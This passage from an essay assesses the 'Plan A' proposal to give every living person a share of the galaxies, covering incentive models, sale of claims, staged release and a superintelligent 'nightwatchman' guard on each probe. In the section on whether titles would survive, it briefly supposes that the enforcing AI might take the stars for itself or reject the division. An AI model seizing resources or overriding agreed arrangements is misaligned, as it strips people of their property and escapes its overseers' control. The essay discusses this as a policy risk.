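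Tordesillas may also lead us to underestimate how long a bad division could last. The line lost its force partly because rivals could build ships, and the crowns' successors were able to abandon it in 1750 even though the original parties had claimed to bind them forever. Their freedom to abandon it made the legitimacy objection less pressing, but successors might not have that freedom if machines enforced the boundaries.

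Governments signed all three agreements, and most of the people they ruled had little say. We therefore can't infer from these cases what would happen if every living person were a party.

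## Assessing a proposal to give every living person a share of the galaxies

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, describes how every living person might be given a share of the galaxies. No government has ever divided unclaimed territory this way. The group presents the course of events in *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation for how the world should handle advanced AI, not as a prediction.

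Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the story in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They raise the limit on AI capability together, stop for several years at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only in 2040. Superintelligent AIs and human governments then plan the settlement of space. According to Alexander, the team moved the galaxy auctions out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find the idea weird. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

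### Who would get what

Everyone alive at the time would get a claim of about the same expected size, or about 2.5 galaxies each on Ord's estimate. People could trade their claims for assets on Earth, so someone with no use for a galaxy could sell it. The proposal considers making people wait before they can sell, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic.

The epilogue also includes a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. That would reduce the ordinary share to 2.25 galaxies and leave 2 billion galaxies for the altruists. If 1% of people qualified, each would get another 25 galaxies.

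Under the proposal, every owner would be bound by universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. The proposal acknowledges that these terms are hard to define, since someone has to decide, for example, which experiences count as bad for the mind that has them. It suggests that advanced AI might have to help work out the exact limits.

If only people alive when the galaxies are divided receive claims, a person or digital mind created afterwards has none. The bans on slavery and torture could protect her, but she would have to get any star from an existing owner or from resources that the living had held back. One suggested variant of the proposal would hold some back by distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

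### Removing the reward for power

The proposal is partly meant to improve how people behave before the galaxies are divided. If people expect bargaining power to determine their shares, they will spend the AI transition competing for that power instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

A model with invented figures illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose two companies each have 10 units of effort to spend on making AI safe or on strengthening their own position. The chance of a good transition is the fraction of all effort that goes to safety, and nobody gets anything after a bad transition. If the companies will split the galaxies equally however they spend their effort, both spend everything on safety, and each expects half the galaxies. If they will instead split the galaxies in proportion to the effort each spent on position, then when one spends 5 units on position, the other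 does best by doing the same. When both do this, the chance of a good transition falls to 50%, and each expects a quarter of the galaxies.

More generally, suppose there are n equal contenders, a fraction w of the galaxies follows position, and the contenders share the rest equally. The chance of a good transition is then:

chance = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)w)

| Part of the galaxies that follows position | Chance with 2 contenders | Chance with 10 contenders |
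|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| All | 50% | 10% |

Every contender in this model does best when shares don't depend on position, so self-interested people have a good reason to fix their shares in advance. But this reason doesn't support giving a share to everyone alive. The farmer in Malawi isn't competing with anyone, and a fixed rule that gave her nothing would remove the incentive to compete for position just as well.

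Critics add that letting people sell their shares brings the reward back. If money can buy galaxies, people will try to get rich before the transition, take reckless bets and oppose safety rules that might delay their profits. In the model, w would be 0.5 if half the galaxies went to people in proportion to the wealth they had built up before the transition.

The tenth for altruists gives people some incentive in the other direction, but an extra 25 galaxies is also a strong reason to fake altruism, and any test of who qualifies will reward people who learn to pass it. The critics also doubt that someone afraid of permanent inequality will respond by behaving well in the hope of a reward. A better argument for the altruists' tenth is that people with impartial concern for others are the most likely to leave something for later beings.

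### What happens when people can sell

Suppose Selma has modest wants and could never use a whole galaxy, while George wants every star he can get. If he offers her a house and a comfortable income for her claim, both gain. A mutual-advantage theorist has no objection, provided George doesn't threaten her. Selma isn't obviously making a mistake by trading a galaxy she will never visit for something she wants.

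But enough of these trades could leave people who were rich before the transition owning most of the reachable universe. The epilogue acknowledges this and treats it as tolerable, because even the poorest people would be rich by present standards. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, report that Plan A is meant to spread the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. Letting people sell their shares freely makes it harder to avoid that concentration.

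Critics compare the proposal to Russia's privatization program in the 1990s, which gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry.

How far this would happen with galaxies depends on the price. Suppose buyers have $50 trillion to spend. At an average price of $10,000 for a whole claim, they could buy out 5 billion people, or more than 60% of everyone alive. At $100,000, they could buy out only 500 million, or about 6%. Some readers of the plan expect few sales because there may not be enough money on Earth to tempt most people.

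The plan's economics also weaken the Russian comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten, every citizen would receive $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 (after adjusting for falling prices). Many Russians sold because they needed the money. Under Plan A, $100,000 would be about three weeks' income by 2035, so nobody would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food. But buyers would be richer too, and someone who doesn't care about space might still sell for very little.

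A critic can reply that people with fewer galaxies could lose years of life rather than luxuries. A galaxy's energy could keep a mind running, and someone with 1,000 galaxies has about 1,000 times as much energy as someone with one. The poorer person might therefore be able to live only about a thousandth as long, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AGI arrived.

Both lives would be extremely long. A person who kept a single star like the Sun could in principle draw a few kilowatts, enough to run a household, for around 10³³ years if she could store the energy. It is hard to say whether a life 1,000 times longer would be 1,000 times better. If it would be, she would be foolish to sell. Otherwise, she would lose much less by selling than the critic suggests.

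Sales of galaxies also affect later beings, which is easy to miss in the dispute about rich and poor. Someone like Selma would probably leave most of her stars unused, and later beings might persuade her to give them a few, whereas George has plans for all of his. Trade therefore moves galaxies away from the people most likely to have stars to spare. Some buyers may want to fill their galaxies with happy people, but those people would still live on terms their creator chose.

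### What owners may do with a galaxy

Other critics worry about what recipients will do with their shares even if nobody sells. Billions of people hold firm religious or political convictions, and some might settle a galaxy to preserve a doctrine forever. The bans on slavery and torture would not stop them from raising every child there to believe it.

Defenders of the plan reply that if such settlements aren't tolerated, there will be an open struggle over which beliefs fill the universe. Europeans fought over religion for generations before most of them settled on tolerating one another, which has worked better. Some defenders would add a right to leave, and they expect doctrines to change within a few hundred or a few thousand years anyway.

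Past doctrines changed because children disagreed with their parents and nobody could prevent it. A believer with an obedient AI could tell it to keep him faithful, and his neighbours might copy him to show that they were just as devout. This could happen without a grand plan for the future. A rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up would help, but a well-informed believer could still bind himself. The rule would also need to make clear whether he may bind his children.

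The worry extends beyond religion. *the most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who owned slaves and beat children were following the norms of their time. We are probably making similar errors, and if we settle space now, enormous numbers of digital minds may have to live with them.

The proposal's general answer is that AIs may by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all these problems. It describes auctions and treaties partly to give a concrete picture, and says that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs. But it concedes that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult, and that this difficulty should have been considered more carefully. If AIs can settle what counts as torture, they can probably also advise on whether the living should divide the universe at all, so it would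 make sense to ask them before handing out the claims.

### Whether the titles would survive

Simon Lermen's essay *on owning galaxies*, published six months before Plan A, criticizes the broader idea that people will soon be able to trade shares in companies like OpenAI for moons and galaxies. It argues that those who expect property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence fail to imagine how different the future could be.

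Plan A can answer that in its story people spend a decade making AI trustworthy before they build superintelligence. But ownership would then depend entirely on whether they had succeeded in designing the AI to respect property titles. Hobbes thought there was no property without a power to enforce it, and after 2040 that power would be a machine. If the machine took the stars for itself, or rejected the division as unfair, the titles would be worthless.

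Even small annual risks to a title add up over the time needed to travel such distances. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a war, a revolution or a change of mind cancels all the titles. The titles then have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. Even a very fast craft would need 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. For a title to have an even chance of lasting that long, the annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 3.6 million.

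Selling galaxies cheaply would make it more likely that the buyers' titles are later cancelled. If buyers got most of the universe for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a government 1,000 years later could easily declare the auction unfair and, if the owners objected, shoot down their probes. Later beings may not lose from this, and they would gain if the people cancelling the titles gave them a share.

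### A guard on every spacecraft

The supplement suggests in passing that every probe sent to another star should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that does nothing but protect people from force and enforce their contracts.

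Courts and police on Earth mostly act after someone breaks the law. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would probably rather strengthen their own defences than intervene. Some harms would also be irreversible. A reckless colony might create suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, discover a way to destroy everything around it at the speed of light. If the chance of such a disaster were only one in a billion per galaxy, we should expect 20 disasters among 20 billion galaxies, and the chance of having none would be about one in 500 million.

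The nightwatchman would therefore have to prevent violations. It would arrive with the first settlers and stay more powerful than anyone else in the star system. It would watch large factories and new AIs closely enough to block any attempt to overpower it, and would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they wished. They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce a contract with people in another galaxy, which neither side could safely do alone.

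An enforcer aboard each probe would still work after a company had launched its probes, unlike a switch controlled from Earth. A mutual-advantage theorist should welcome such an enforcer, because it would hold the parties to their agreement even when they no longer needed one another.

Forethought admits that the nightwatchman could lock in a bad set of rules, and that identical copies could all share a fault. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all have a faulty guard. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to be faulty, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 10%. If a single rogue colony could destroy everyone else, using ten designs would be more dangerous than using one.

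The guards would also need to watch people closely, and no present government deserves that much power. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal unless designers could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

The code that the nightwatchman enforces matters more to later beings than how reliably it does so. A ban on destroying the universe protects them as much as anyone else, but a rule that protects the first owners' titles keeps them from claiming a share. The woman in Andromeda who owns nothing could hope that her landlord's machines would one day break down, but she would have no such hope if a reliable nightwatchman enforced the landlord's title.

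Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities could update the rules, for example after a vote by everyone. If the vote included Andromeda, sending the question, collecting the answers and announcing the result would each take 2.5 million years. The guards might also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but most of the stars would have occupants by then.

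### Shares that nobody can sell

One amendment would ban all transfers of shares, including sales, loans secured on a share and thousand-year leases. Most countries already ban people from selling their organs, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. The argument is that if a share of the galaxies determines how long its owner can live, she shouldn't be able to sell it either.

If Selma and George are self-interested, both would want to lift the ban after the transition, because both would gain by trading. Before the transition, they might both prefer to keep it, because it removes the reward for getting rich first. In the model with two contenders, replacing a division based entirely on position with a fixed equal split doubles what each can expect.

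The ban protects the poor of the founding generation but does very little for anyone later. All the galaxies would still have owners from the first day, so none would be left for later decisions. The ban might even make the woman in Andromeda worse off, because she could not save up to buy a star and the owner could not legally grant her a long lease.

Much would depend on what happened when an owner died. If shares returned to a common pool, as Jefferson thought a man's land returned to society, later people could divide them again. If accidents killed one owner in 10,000 each year, half the shares would return within about 7,000 years. But an owner who kept copies of her mind in several star systems might never die, in which case her share would never return to the pool.

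### Releasing a tenth at a time

The proposal includes an alternative that would release 10% of the endowment now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Each living person would begin with a quarter of a galaxy, or at least 12 billion stars. The first release would leave 90% of the endowment to later decisions, and 70% would still have no owners after the third.

Whoever held power at each date would decide on that release. If the population grew by 1% a year and nobody died, newcomers would make up 63% of it after a century. So if the second tenth were shared among everyone then alive, it could go to later beings as well as to the original parties.

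A rule that divided each release equally among everyone then alive would let owners gain larger shares by copying themselves. If one owner used his first share to make 80 billion copies of himself, and 8 billion other people were entitled to shares, the copies would take 91% of the next tenth. Supporters of staged release suggest treating copies as a single person. That would stop exact duplicates from collecting extra shares, but the owner could instead create different minds designed to be loyal to him, so someone would need to apply the tests of designed consent before each release.

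Waiting also reduces what can be shared, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. If each interval were ten times longer than the last, the final tenth would be released after 10 billion years. On Ord's estimates, this schedule would lose about 10% of the endowment if every release were a cross-section of near and far galaxies and nobody could set out for galaxies before their release. Almost all of the loss comes from the last two releases. Releasing those two tenths with the eighth, after 100 million years, would reduce the total loss to about 0.6%.

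The living could avoid most of that loss by releasing the farthest galaxies first, since those leave our reach soonest. But an owner on Earth would never receive anything from them, so self-interested people would want the nearest galaxies first, and that order wastes the most.

Staging also reduces jockeying less than it appears to in the model. If only the first tenth were allocated by position, two contenders would have a 91% chance of a good transition, but only if they expected to share the other nine tenths equally. If they expected those nine tenths to go to strangers, they would care only about the first tenth and fight over it as hard as they would have fought over everything.

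### Allocating only the nearest stars

A third amendment would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now. Later contests or civic processes would assign the space beyond that in shells 1,000 light years thick. Very roughly 10 million stars lie within the first 1,000 light years, out of at least 10²¹ in the reachable universe, so later decisions would cover all but about one star in 100 trillion.

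Eight hundred people would have to share each star, a much smaller share than the earlier offer of 2.5 galaxies. A star like the Sun would still give each of them over 20 billion times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Most stars are much fainter than the Sun, but even a thousandth of that amount would satisfy anyone with ordinary wants. Someone who values every star equally would give up almost everything, and would agree only if he expected to do well in later rounds.

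A rule that opened one new shell every 1,000 years would hardly delay settlement. Light takes 1,000 years to cross a shell, so no craft leaving Earth now could reach one before the rule opened it. Nobody would therefore have a practical need to own a shell much earlier. Craft would have to set out before anyone knew who would own their destination, but they could travel on behalf of whichever group later won the right to settle there.

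There would be about 16.5 million shells, and people far from Earth would have to make most of the decisions. Those already living near the edge would be best placed to make them, but also to favour themselves. Early winners could use their stars to become cleverer or more numerous and then win the next round. Supporters accept that later rounds would need some adjustment for this, but point out that people could correct mistakes between rounds, which they couldn't do after a single permanent division.

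| Design | Allocated now | Left to later decisions | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that people can sell | Everything | Nothing, except what owners choose to give or sell | Owners, increasingly the richest buyers |
| Shares that nobody can sell | Everything | Nothing, unless shares return when owners die | Each owner, within her own share |
| A tenth at a time | 10% | 90%, falling to 70% after a millennium | Whoever holds power at each release |
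| The first 1,000 light years | About 10 million stars | Almost everything | Later contests or civic bodies, mostly far from Earth |

Both staged designs need someone to guard the unallocated stars. The first owners will be tempted to take them, and beings who don't exist yet can't stop those owners. A nightwatchman that protected unowned stars as strictly as owned ones would help later beings much more than one that protected only owned stars.

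### Who would accept the proposal

A mutual-advantage theorist could accept the core of Plan A. The United States and China can each do the other serious harm, and neither is certain to win a race, so both gain from an agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes how they would keep their power roughly equal by raising the limit on AI together and restricting rapid economic growth to zones that both can monitor. If their economies started at the same size and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. The weaker country would soon have little to bargain with.

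The theorist would find less reason to include anyone outside the two powers. In Alexander's account, other countries join as observers with some say and get a share of the wealth, although the two powers could manage without them. He calls this "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". In Hobbes's terms it is a free gift, and the recipients could not complain if the two powers withdrew it before making a binding promise. The same is true of the 2.5 galaxies for the farmer in Malawi, unless leaving her out would start a fight that the powers wanted to avoid.

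He could accept free sale, and enforcement on every probe if it worked. He would support bans on torture and slavery only where they protected the parties or beings the parties cared about. He might prefer a staged release if he was unsure how strong he would be in a century, but he would have no reason of his own to make sure that newcomers got a share.

A critic who thinks that later beings have claims would start with those bans and want to extend them. A mind designed to be content with nothing is arguably not a slave, so its owner could keep everything it produced without breaking the rules. The critic could also accept equal shares for the living as a way of ending the race, as long as the shares were temporary or covered only a small part of the endowment. She would reject permanent title to everything within reach, whether or not people could sell it.

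In practice, both have reason to support an early agreement between the rival powers and a ban on reckless expansion. They would disagree mainly about who should get the 90% in later releases, and about whether today's parties may cancel those releases if they become strong enough to take the stars themselves.

| Test | Result for the proposal | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a party? | Everyone alive gets a claim, but only a few powers need to agree | The others depend on goodwill or on the powers' wish to avoid a fight |
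| What is the starting point? | Equal claims replace the threats people could make | Wealth from before the transition can buy most of the claims |
| How do people split the gains? | About 2.5 galaxies each, or 2.25 if altruists get a tenth | Nobody has a reliable way to identify altruists |
| Do overlapping lives bring in later people? | Only through gifts, purchases or later releases | Owners with capable machines may need nothing from the young |
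| Which living people have leverage? | Joint control of chips keeps the two main powers in rough balance | After 2040 the balance depends on the machines that enforce the deal |
| Did makers design created minds to agree? | Bans on slavery and torture exclude the worst treatment | They may permit a mind whose maker designed it to want nothing |
| Do the living have authority over successors? | Not for a permanent division, since later people have no say in it | Updates to the rules could give them one, but votes between galaxies take millions of years |
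| Is it permanent appropriation? | Yes on nearly every criterion, if everything gets an owner at once | Staged release avoids most of this only if someone protects the unallocated stars |
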